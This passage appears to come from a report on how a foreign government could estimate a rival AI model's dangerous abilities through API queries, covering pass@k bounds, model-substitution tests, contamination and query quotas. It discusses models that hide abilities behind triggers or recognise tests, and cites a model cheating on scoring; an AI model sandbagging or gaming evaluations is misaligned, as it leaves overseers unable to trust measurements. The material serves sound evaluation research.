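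The theorem assumes that the evaluator draws inputs independently from a fixed distribution, that a trigger always reveals the model's hidden ability, and that the model's behavior on other inputs shows no sign of it. If the model succeeded on only 80% of triggers, the evaluator would need a quarter more inputs. Detection would be easier if the model behaved slightly oddly on inputs close to its triggers, because the evaluator could use that behavior to search for them.

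Evaluators can also choose each query based on earlier answers. Srivastava proves that this doesn't help against triggers scattered at random over all possible inputs, since every new query has the same chance ε of hitting one. The chance of finding any in m queries is at most mε, or 10% in the example. But triggers scattered this way are, on average, just as rare in real use as in testing, so the risk the evaluator would miss is correspondingly small.

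A trigger can be rare in tests and common in use only if the real inputs differ from the test inputs in some way the evaluator has missed. Srivastava gives the innocent example of a self-driving car tested on very few snowy roads and sold to someone who lives where it snows. In the worst case, the trigger works like a password that only the people deploying the model can produce. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, no evaluator with realistic computing power could then tell the unsafe model from a safe one, unless something outside the model let the evaluator generate valid passwords.

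Adaptive querying is more useful when the trigger has a recognisable structure, such as a topic, a language or a style of request. The fraction ε depends on which inputs the evaluator chooses. If imitating real users raises ε from one in a million to one in a thousand, the evaluator needs 3,000 inputs instead of 3 million.

Srivastava's results are about the worst models that could exist, and the preprint says they do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. It refers to emerging evidence that models can tell tests from real use, but contains no experiments of its own. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is indirect evidence, since the model could evidently act on the fact that it was being scored. But it cheated to score higher, which does not show that it would ever fail on purpose.

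Scher and Thiergart list a proof of sufficient elicitation among the things that would be useful in a verification regime. It would show that an evaluation is reliable even if the model or its developer were sandbagging. They think such a proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

### What the developer can change

Even without any deception by the model, a developer can produce misleading counts by giving the evaluator's account a weaker model, filtering the answers, or replacing the model between queries.

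Stored answers can distort the estimate. Suppose a task has p = 0.2 and the service saves its first answer, then returns it whenever the same prompt arrives. There is an 80% chance that the first answer is a failure, in which case all 1,000 attempts fail and the usual formula puts p below 0.3%, even though the evaluator has sampled the model only once. A service may also cache answers without intending to deceive. Fireworks AI, a commercial provider, disclosed in 2024 that it used a form of caching as a routine optimisation. Word-for-word repetition of long answers would reveal the caching, unless the service stored a variety of answers to the same prompt.

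Most research on model substitution concerns commercial fraud, in which a company advertises one model and serves a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a dishonest provider could recognise likely audit queries and answer only those with the genuine model. A developer hiding a dangerous ability would instead give the evaluator the weaker model while other customers or its own staff used the stronger one. The statistical problem is much the same, so methods for detecting the fraud are a reasonable starting point.

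Asking a model to identify itself works poorly. Cai and colleagues found that models usually knew their family name and developer but not their size or numerical precision, and that they often claimed another identity when given a hidden instruction to do so. Comparing outputs word for word also fails. Even with random sampling switched off, answers from commercial services to 100 prompts never exactly matched those from the same models run locally, probably because the hardware and software differed.

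### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Since exact matching fails, an auditor has to compare distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by sending the same prompts to two sources and measuring how similar the answers are within each source and between them. Their preferred measure of similarity counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (or the same character, when the service returns only text). The distance between the sources is

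similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B.

For example, two answers from the same source might match in 6 of 50 positions on average, and answers from different sources in only 4. The distance is then 6 + 6 − 2 × 4 = 4. If both sources served the same model, all three averages would be equal and the distance would be zero, apart from chance. The auditor can find out how large a distance chance could produce by shuffling the answers between the two sources many times and recalculating the distance each time.

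In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, the test detected altered versions of a model with a median power of 77%. The alterations were reduced numerical precision and watermarking, which leaves a statistical mark in the text. Substituting a different model was easier to detect, with a power of 100% except between close relatives in Meta's Llama family, where it was about 75%.

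Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven had output distributions that differed from those of the weights Meta had released, and some of the differences were as large as those between unrelated models. A difference does not establish fraud, since a provider may have changed a setting or made a mistake. It also does not measure ability. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two endpoints' output distributions correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy.

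In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code, then tested it on continuing passages from Wikipedia. The test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the examples. This is encouraging for an evaluator who worries about concealment, because a developer who fine-tunes a model to hide one ability may also change its answers on unrelated prompts. A separate filter that acts only on dangerous requests would not change those answers.

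The test needs a trusted sample for comparison. For an open-weight model, the evaluator can produce one by running the weights. For a closed foreign model, they can use answers collected earlier from the same endpoint, which Gao and colleagues suggest as a way to detect changes over time. An evaluator could mix a few hundred neutral prompts into a long series of attempts and compare the answers to them from the first half with those from the second. A significant difference would mean that the attempts should not be pooled to estimate a single p. This test would be much more sensitive than comparing success rates, which can barely distinguish three completions in ten attempts from six in ten.

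They could also compare their own account with one that the developer does not associate with them. But if the developer serves the same weakened model to all outsiders, the results will match. A match shows only that both accounts reach the same model, which may not be the developer's best.

### When only some answers come from another model

A provider can make detection harder by using the substitute for only a fraction ρ of the answers, which multiplies the distance defined above by ρ². With a substitute for 20% of the answers, the distance in the example falls from 4 to 0.16. Chance variation is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers collected, so the auditor needs about 25 times as many.

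Cai and colleagues observed this loss of power. When 20% of a large Llama model's answers came from a version with reduced precision, the test rejected equality about 5% of the time, as often as it would if nothing had changed. On smaller models, it mostly failed to detect reduced precision even when every answer came from the altered version. Gao and colleagues reported much better results, so it is risky to rely on one published figure for the test's power.

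Later tests score each answer using the weights of the model that the provider claims to serve. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer per prompt from the service and compares it with many answers from a local copy. *DiFR* (2025), a study of how to verify a model's outputs, puts the typical number at 100 local answers per prompt. The auditor scores all the answers by how highly the local model ranks their tokens. If the service runs the same model, its answer's score is equally likely to fall at any position among the local scores, so a pattern of unusually high or low positions reveals a difference.

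Such tests must account for differences between honest providers, which choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), an October preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this problem. The method first calculates how surprising each answer is under the claimed model. It then adjusts the assumed temperature until the answers as a whole look typical, and counts those that remain extremely surprising. An endpoint fails if the count exceeds what the genuine model would produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

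| Test | Requests to the service | What the auditor needs | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | 250 trusted answers | 77% (median) when all answers come from an altered version |
| Rank test, as adapted in *API-TAIL* | 200 | the weights, and 100 local answers per prompt | 0% when a tenth of answers come from a substitute |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | the weights | at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings when a tenth of answers come from a substitute |

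API-TAIL raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits on 26 honest endpoints. The zero in the second row comes from a competitor's comparison, which calibrated the rank test to tolerate every legitimate configuration. The test might do better if the auditor knew the provider's settings. API-TAIL almost never caught one substitute, an earlier release of the same model served from its developer's own platform with default settings. Doubling the requests to 400 did not help, though the method usually caught the same release when another company hosted it.

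Both methods require the weights of the claimed model. A foreign evaluator who has the weights can test the model's abilities on their own computers, and needs these audits only to check that the hosted version is the same. For a closed model, where verifying identity is most pressing, the evaluator can only compare samples of text.

Occasional random substitution matters less for ability testing than for paying customers. If a weaker model answers a randomly chosen tenth of the attempts, the observed success rate p falls by at most a tenth of its value, which is usually less than the sampling error. To hide an ability, the developer would have to replace nearly all the answers to dangerous prompts. It could leave all other answers unchanged, and a comparison based on Wikipedia passages would then not detect the substitution.

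The evaluator can run the comparison on the dangerous prompts themselves, sending them from two accounts. A difference in the results would be good evidence that the developer treats one account specially. If there is no difference, the developer may still be screening prompts by content, regardless of who sends them.

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method reliably detects substitution by a determined adversary. They recommend trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can certify what code and data they are running. In their test with a small model on one chip, this protection reduced total output by about 3% when the service was busy. Scher and Thiergart describe how such an environment could compute a digital fingerprint of the model during evaluation and again during deployment, so that an inspector could check that they match. The check would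 work even if the developer were dishonest, provided it participated. However, they doubt that existing chips could withstand tampering by a well-resourced state. The fingerprint also would not solve the first problem, since a model that recognises tests would still recognise them inside the trusted environment.

### Each query discloses the task

A developer can read whatever an evaluator sends to its service, so after the first attempt at a task it has the full prompt and can work out the answer, block the request or add the task to its training data. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) cites earlier work that names calls to a closed service and text collected from the internet as the two main ways test items end up in training data.

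Developers usually have a motive to raise their scores, and training on the test makes a model look more capable than it is. A success then shows that the model can do that task, perhaps from memory, but is poor evidence that it can do others. A developer that wants its model to look harmless could instead train it to fail the same tasks. The upper limit that the evaluator calculates would then hold for the disclosed tasks but few others.

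Talwar studies what an evaluator can still learn from test items that the developer may have trained on. In the basic setting, the evaluator sees only the model's answers to those items and wants to estimate its average score over the distribution of inputs that matter. Talwar proves that this is possible only if a small number of inputs make up nearly all of that distribution.

The proof uses two models that give the same answers to every test item. On all other inputs, one is always right and the other is always wrong. The evaluator sees identical results, so must give both models the same estimate. If the test items account for 1% of real use, the true scores are 99 points apart, and the estimate is off by at least 49.5 points for one of them. In general, if k test items are enough to estimate accuracy to within five points on average, then some set of at most k inputs must account for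 at least 90% of real use.

Some distributions meet that condition. Talwar's example is a transit agency's chatbot, which has to answer "How much is a monthly pass?" correctly whether or not the question was in its training data. Even then, if there are k common inputs, the evaluator may need about k times as many test items as with fresh ones. Cyberattacks on unknown flaws fall far short of the condition, because each flaw is new and a list of a few hundred old ones covers very little of what an attacker might try.

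Talwar also assumes that the model is a fixed function that gives the evaluator the same answers as everyone else. This matters for a foreign evaluator, because if the developer treats the evaluator's account specially, even a short list of common inputs offers no protection. However, Talwar acknowledges that the negative result relies on a very adversarial developer, which is an extreme assumption for ordinary commercial testing but less so for a rival state.

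Fresh tasks with known answers restore the usual guarantees. An evaluator who draws about 185 of them at random and has the model attempt each one once can estimate the model's average success rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the developer had trained on before. Because these tasks are expensive to write, Talwar also studies fresh inputs whose answers the evaluator does not know.

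Consistency checks can help when the right answers follow a known pattern. Suppose the correct rule is to multiply a number by some constant. To check the model's answer for 12, the evaluator can pick a random number r, ask for the answers for 12 + r and r, and subtract the second from the first. The difference will match the answer for 12 if the model has learned the rule, but usually won't if it has only memorised that answer. The evaluator still needs enough known answers to determine the rule, because a model could consistently follow the wrong one.

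Evaluators can loosely apply the same idea to finding software flaws, although that task has no such algebra, by changing a task's details while keeping its difficulty. Talwar mentions studies in which models did considerably worse on multiple-choice questions after researchers shuffled the options. An evaluator could likewise place a known type of flaw in a new program. If the model's success rate drops sharply, the earlier successes probably came from memory.

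Repeated sampling makes it hard to keep a task fresh, because it sends the same task hundreds or thousands of times. By the last attempt, the developer may have had the task for weeks. Making all the attempts quickly gives the developer less time to retrain the model, but they could still add a filter within hours.

An evaluator can check for this by writing more tasks than they need and holding back a random half. Suppose that some months later a model solves 30 of 40 disclosed tasks but only 15 of the 40 held-back ones, with one attempt at each. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the developer has probably trained on the disclosed tasks. A gap in the opposite direction would suggest that somebody taught the model to fail the disclosed tasks or blocked them. If the model or a filter recognises dangerous tasks by their subject, the model will do equally badly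 on both halves and the comparison won't detect it. The check also uses up the reserve, since the held-back tasks are now in the developer's logs too.

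## How many queries a foreign evaluator needs

Each attempt reveals the task to the developer, costs money and uses up part of an account's allowance. The number of attempts needed depends on what the evaluator wants to show, so the evaluator has to decide that before testing. About 300 attempts will probably produce at least one success if the model succeeds once in a hundred tries, but showing that an attacker with 1,000 attempts would very probably fail takes about 58,000.

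### Attempts for each kind of claim

Suppose a model succeeds on a task with probability p. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the evaluator needs enough attempts to bring (1 − p)^n down to 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p),

which is about 3/p when p is small. That means 29 attempts for a p of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026), submitted for publication in May, uses the same formula for upper limits. An evaluator who planned 299 attempts and saw no success can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 1%.

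A single success gives only a weak lower limit and may be a scoring error, so an evaluator may want to plan for two. If p is 1%, the evaluator needs 473 attempts for a 95% chance of at least two successes.

To claim with 95% confidence that pass@k is at most 5%, the evaluator needs n failures and no successes, with

n ≥ k × ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4k.

To make the claim for each of 20 tasks with joint 95% confidence, the evaluator replaces the first 0.05 with 0.05/20. This doubles the factor to about 117, so a claim about 100 attempts requires 11,681 failures on each task, or 233,620 in all. A claim about the average pass@100 over the 20 tasks requires only a fortieth of that total, but it could be true even if one of the tasks were easy.

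These figures assume that every attempt fails, but even a fairly safe model may occasionally succeed. A model with a true pass@k of 1%, well under the 5% limit, has a 44% chance of at least one success in 58.4 × k attempts. If the evaluator decides beforehand to tolerate up to three successes, the test takes about 151 × k attempts, and the same model would meet the standard 93% of the time.

### The k in an upper bound

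An evaluator whose 10,000 attempts all fail can claim a pass@k of at most 5% only for k up to 171. Reporting that the model "cannot" do the task would leave out this limit. The evaluator should state k and say which attackers are limited to that many attempts.

The service's rate limit may set k for an attacker with an ordinary account. An evaluator with an ordinary account faces the same limit, so it can make only as many attempts as the attacker, but it needs about 58 times as many. A rival that holds the weights has no such limit and pays only for hardware and electricity. If the rival could make a million attempts, the evaluator would need about 58 million failures.

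Establishing a lower bound takes far fewer attempts. An attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, and an evaluator needs about 3/p for a good chance of seeing a success. An evaluator who can make three times as many attempts as an attacker can therefore probably find what that attacker would find.

Kaur calculates when a record without failures stops being useful. If an evaluator can run 100,000 independent trials and wants such a record to halve the odds that a model's rate of harmful answers is p rather than p/2, p must be above about one in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

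A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones can also replace many queries. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a red-team campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign would then lower the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. An evaluator trying to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from half that rate would need about 4,400 clean answers to shift the odds as much.

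### When to stop

An evaluator who only needs to show that a model has an ability can stop at the first success. If that success comes on attempt 1,000, the one-sided 95% lower limit on the success rate per attempt, p, is about 0.005%, whether the evaluator had planned to make 1,000 attempts or to stop at the first success.

The upper limit on the success rate depends on the stopping rule. If the evaluator planned 1,000 attempts and got one success, the limit is 0.47%. If the evaluator planned to stop at the first success and got it on attempt 1,000, the limit is 0.30%, because it is then calculated from the probability of 999 failures in a row. A report should therefore give the stopping rule along with the counts.

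Stopping at the first success also makes the obvious estimate of p, one divided by the number of attempts, too high on average. If p is 0.1%, the estimate averages 0.69% over many repetitions, nearly seven times the true value, because a few early successes produce very large estimates.

Restarting the count after a success is a more serious error. Suppose an evaluator dismisses each success as a glitch, starts again, and declares p below 1% after 299 failures in a row. The 5% error rate applies only if those failures are the first 299 attempts. If p is exactly 1%, the chance of such a run somewhere in 3,000 attempts is 81%.

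Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, lets an evaluator check the results after every attempt. The evaluator chooses two values of p, say 1% for a dangerous model and 0.1% for an acceptable one, and keeps a running likelihood ratio of the lower value to the higher. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. The evaluator rejects 1% if the ratio reaches 20, and rejects 0.1% if it falls to 1/20. The chance of wrongly rejecting either value is at most 5%.

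With no successes, this test ends after 332 attempts, slightly more than the 299 of the fixed plan. One success extends it to 587 attempts, while two in the first 179 are enough to reject 0.1%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026), a preprint from Fujitsu Research of Europe, shows that the guarantee against wrongly clearing a model holds even if the model's success probability varies between attempts, as long as it never drops below the rejected value.

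Close comparisons require many trials even with sequential testing. Singh applies a classical lower bound on the average number of trials a test needs. Under this bound, a test needs an average of at least about 23,000 trials to exclude a rate of 46% when the true rate is 45%, with a 95% chance of success and a 0.6% risk of error. An evaluator who wants to show that a new version of a model is slightly weaker than the old one needs trials on a similar scale.

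Chang points out that Wald's test suits a choice between two values fixed in advance. An evaluator who wants a limit on p at any moment can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. One simple version compares the likelihood at each p with the average likelihood over all values from 0 to 1, and rules out any p that is 20 times less likely than the average. After n failures and no successes, this gives

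p ≤ 1 − (1/(20(n + 1)))^(1/n).

After 1,000 failures, the limit is 0.99%, compared with 0.30% for an evaluator who had planned exactly 1,000 attempts. Lowering the 0.99% limit to 0.30% would take about 3,700 failures. These intervals require more attempts, but a foreign evaluator may well need them because they remain valid even if the developer watches the results and chooses when to cut off access.

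### Dividing a budget between tasks and attempts

If the claim is about one named task, only attempts at that task help. An evaluator with a list of such tasks can stop attempting each one after its first success and use the remaining attempts on the unsolved tasks. With a cap of 299 attempts per task, a task with a 10% chance of success per attempt would take about 10 attempts on average, and one with a 1% chance would take about 95.

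To estimate the average success rate over a class of tasks, it is usually better to add tasks than to add attempts per task. In the invented task set used earlier, where p follows a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution, one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks give 3.2 points, and 100 attempts at each of ten tasks give 9.5.

*FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests AI agents on physics research, has 56 tasks with three trials each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2% of the trials at its highest setting. If the 168 trials were independent, the 95% margin of error would be ±6.4 percentage points. Resampling whole tasks, to account for similar results across trials of the same task, gives a wider interval of 13.7% to 33.9%. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of professional spreadsheet work, has 70 tasks with at most five attempts at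 each. The choice of tasks alone can contribute a standard error of up to six points, which more attempts at the same tasks would not reduce.

New tasks also cost money, because experts have to write them. The standard formula for sampling in two stages gives the best number of attempts per task as

√((cost of a task/cost of an attempt) × (W/V)),

where W is the average of p(1 − p) and V is the variance of p between tasks. For the Beta(0.5, 1) set, W/V is 1.5. If a task costs $30,000 to write and an attempt costs $300, the evaluator should make about 12 attempts per task. With free tasks, one attempt each would be best.

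This formula applies only to the average success rate. Forecasting pass@k for a large k takes more attempts per task.

### What the attempts cost

A mathematics benchmark gives prices for long, difficult attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. In the official run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

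If $300 is the price of one attempt, the formulas above translate into money as follows.

| Claim | Attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing a success if p is 1% | 299 | $90,000 |
| 95% chance of seeing a success if p is 0.1% | 2,995 | $0.9 million |
| pass@10 at most 5%, one task | 585 | $176,000 |
| pass@100 at most 5%, one task | 5,841 | $1.8 million |
| pass@1,000 at most 5%, one task | 58,404 | $17.5 million |
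| pass@100 at most 5% for each of 20 tasks | 233,620 | $70 million |

A state could afford most of these sums, though probably not for many models a year. Time is also a constraint. If 3,000 attempts each took the full 72 hours and the service allowed 100 at once, they would take 90 days. For short questions, 3,000 attempts at one cent per answer would cost only $30.

Epoch AI spent more than the $300 limit on each attempt that ran out of budget. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so their software calculated costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. The actual prices were about twice as high, so these attempts cost $545 to $572 each. At that price, 3,000 attempts would cost about $1.7 million. They put the cost of the whole official run at roughly $20,000, which appears to count each failed attempt at $300. At the actual prices,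 the run cost about $37,000.

Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra used larger budgets and varied agent set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
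| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

The rise from two to five may reflect larger budgets, which change p itself, as well as more attempts, and these data cannot separate the two effects. Every recorded solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so none would have counted under the official limit. One came from the official run, in which GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 1 for $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it for exceeding the budget.

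The attempts cost over $220,000 in total. The published counts imply about 200 completed attempts, so each cost about $1,100 on average. On 56 of the unsolved conjectures, the model made between two and five attempts each, 172 in total, and all failed. Even five failures on one problem are consistent with a p of up to 45%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, including the five. Many of the solutions came from a set of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. These solutions show that GPT-6 Astra's failures were weak evidence about what would soon be possible, though not that it could have solved those problems with more attempts.

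### Attempts in current evaluations

Developers' own safety reports often rest on far fewer attempts than these formulas require. Singh looked for results at or near zero in documents that eight developers published between January 2025 and August 2026, and generally chose the earliest suitable one from each. Three developers gave counts, all in 2025 documents. The last column of the table applies the exact one-sided 95% limit to a single task, assuming that Anthropic made 30 attempts at each of its four tasks.

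| Model and test | Reported result | p for one task at most |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini, a task involving the protein model AlphaFold | no success in 10 attempts | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reverse engineering of software | none of 4 tasks solved, pass@30 | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Hack the Box security challenges | none of 13 solved, 5 to 30 attempts each | 9.5% to 45% |

An evaluator needs 59 failures to bound the success rate of a single attempt at 5%, so none of these records supports that bound for a named task. The claims Singh selected for Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft did not include the number of trials. Singh cautions that claims selected this way cannot show how common such reporting is, and that the same developers may give counts elsewhere.

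Other recent benchmarks use similarly few attempts per task. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) runs each task eight times and treats pass@8 as an indication of current agents' ceiling. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage by AI agents, uses between 8 and 32 runs for most tasks. It reports that after eight runs without damage, the two-sided confidence interval for the damage rate still extends up to 37%. On another task, a model caused damage in 4 of 16 runs. At that rate, a single-run audit would miss the problem three times in four.

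Governments have mostly compared foreign models with domestic ones on large sets of tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. It found V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported.

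The figures in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggest that such comparisons may involve only one attempt per challenge. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of 285 security challenges, with a standard error of 2.9 points. One attempt at each challenge would give that error. Several attempts at each would give a similar error only if the model nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed on any given challenge. The errors for the other models that CAISI itself ran on the full set are also consistent with one attempt per challenge. This is an efficient way to rank models by average score, but it gives almost no information about what an attacker could do with 100 attempts.

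The governments made only ten attempts per model at long attacks, as in the tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on the simulated corporate network. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, so 3,000 attempts could use up to 300 billion tokens.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running the model on rented servers instead of querying Z.ai's service, so no rate limit applied and Z.ai could not see the tasks. CAISI checked that it was running the model properly by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. It warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on safeguards. Attackers can also sample from open weights without a rate limit, so evaluators need to consider pass@k at a much larger k, which having the weights also lets them measure.

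Evaluating a model without its weights can make the results less certain, as it did for Kimi K3. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July and said they could run only selected cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. CAISI's estimate of the model's overall cyber ability therefore rested on one benchmark and had a wider confidence interval than its estimates for other models.

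### Obstacles to heavy querying

Even a small evaluation can run into an account limit. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for testing whether AI agents can be trusted, made only one attempt per task. It was meant to include Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its free account had no quota for that model, so it tested the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash instead and had to report the results separately. Its software also had to be changed to wait when a service limited its request rate, and to keep one failed task from cancelling the rest of a model's tests.

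At a limit of 50 attempts a day, 3,000 attempts would take 60 days, and the developer might update the model in that time. Opening more accounts would shorten the wait, but the terms of service may forbid it. If the developer later closed some of those accounts, their success counts would be incomplete, and which attempts were missing might depend on the results.

Heavy querying is also likely to attract the developer's attention, because thousands of requests to break into a simulated network look much like preparation for a real attack. The developer has good reason to block them. American evaluators can avoid this by agreement with the developer. CAISI tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities. A foreign evaluator with an ordinary account would have to count blocked attempts as failures or leave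 them out, and neither choice would show what the model can do without the safeguards.

Developers may also suspect that the evaluator is collecting answers for distillation. This suspicion already affects how people interpret results. The full headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Someone collecting varied training data would send many different prompts, not the same 20 prompts 10,000 times each. But this difference doesn't rule out distillation, because someone training a model to solve hard problems might also sample each problem thousands of times and keep only the correct answers. Verified successes on dangerous tasks would be valuable for that purpose, and a rival state could not easily prove that it had deleted them.

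### Terms of a query quota

Two governments could settle many of these problems by negotiating a quota, whose size should depend on the claim they want to test. Suppose they agree on 299 attempts at each of 20 tasks. At $300 per attempt, the 5,980 attempts would cost about $1.8 million. For any task with a p of at least 1%, the evaluator would have at least a 95% chance of seeing a success. If every attempt failed, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence that the average pass@100 over the 20 tasks was at most 4.9%. But to have 95% confidence in the limits for all 20 individual tasks at once, the evaluator would have to set each limit at 87%. Both sides should agree beforehand which of these statements the test is meant to support, or they will disagree about what a result with no successes shows.

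The agreement would also have to fix everything that defines p: the model version, the prompt, the tools, the scorer, and the tokens and time allowed per attempt. It should state whether the safeguards are on or off. A minimum rate of attempts per day would keep the test short enough to finish on one model version, and the developer would have to exempt the evaluator's accounts from automatic blocking. To check for special treatment, the evaluator could ask to use part of the quota through accounts the developer cannot identify.

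Each attempt needs a fresh start. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster training of AI agents, does this in its own tests by resetting the environment and the agent's history for every attempt and passing on no feedback from earlier ones. A quota would also have to ban stored answers. It should specify when testing ends and include sequential limits if either side may stop early.

Evaluators need a separate rule for attempts that break down, and current benchmarks use different ones. *GDP.xlsx* leaves out attempts that end in an error or run past 60 minutes. *FrontierPhysics* counts missing results as failures. *ThunderSync* allows a replacement only when the infrastructure failed, records every retry, and counts refusals and exhausted budgets as failures.

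None of these rules is safe by itself for setting an upper bound on a rival's model, because the developer runs the infrastructure and could interrupt attempts that were about to succeed. Replacing those attempts would not help if the developer interrupted the successful replacements too. The cautious rule is to count every unexplained interruption as a possible success. If 1% of the 5,980 attempts were interrupted without explanation, the evaluator would have to count about 60 possible successes and could no longer claim an average p below 1%. A quota therefore has to cap the number of lost attempts as well as guarantee the number of completed ones.

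Under the last terms, the evaluator would promise not to train models on the answers, and the developer would promise not to train on the tasks or pass them to anyone else. Neither could fully verify the other's promise. The evaluator could use held-back tasks to look for signs that the developer had trained on the others, and the developer could limit the quota to a few prompts, so the answers would be of little use for building a general model.
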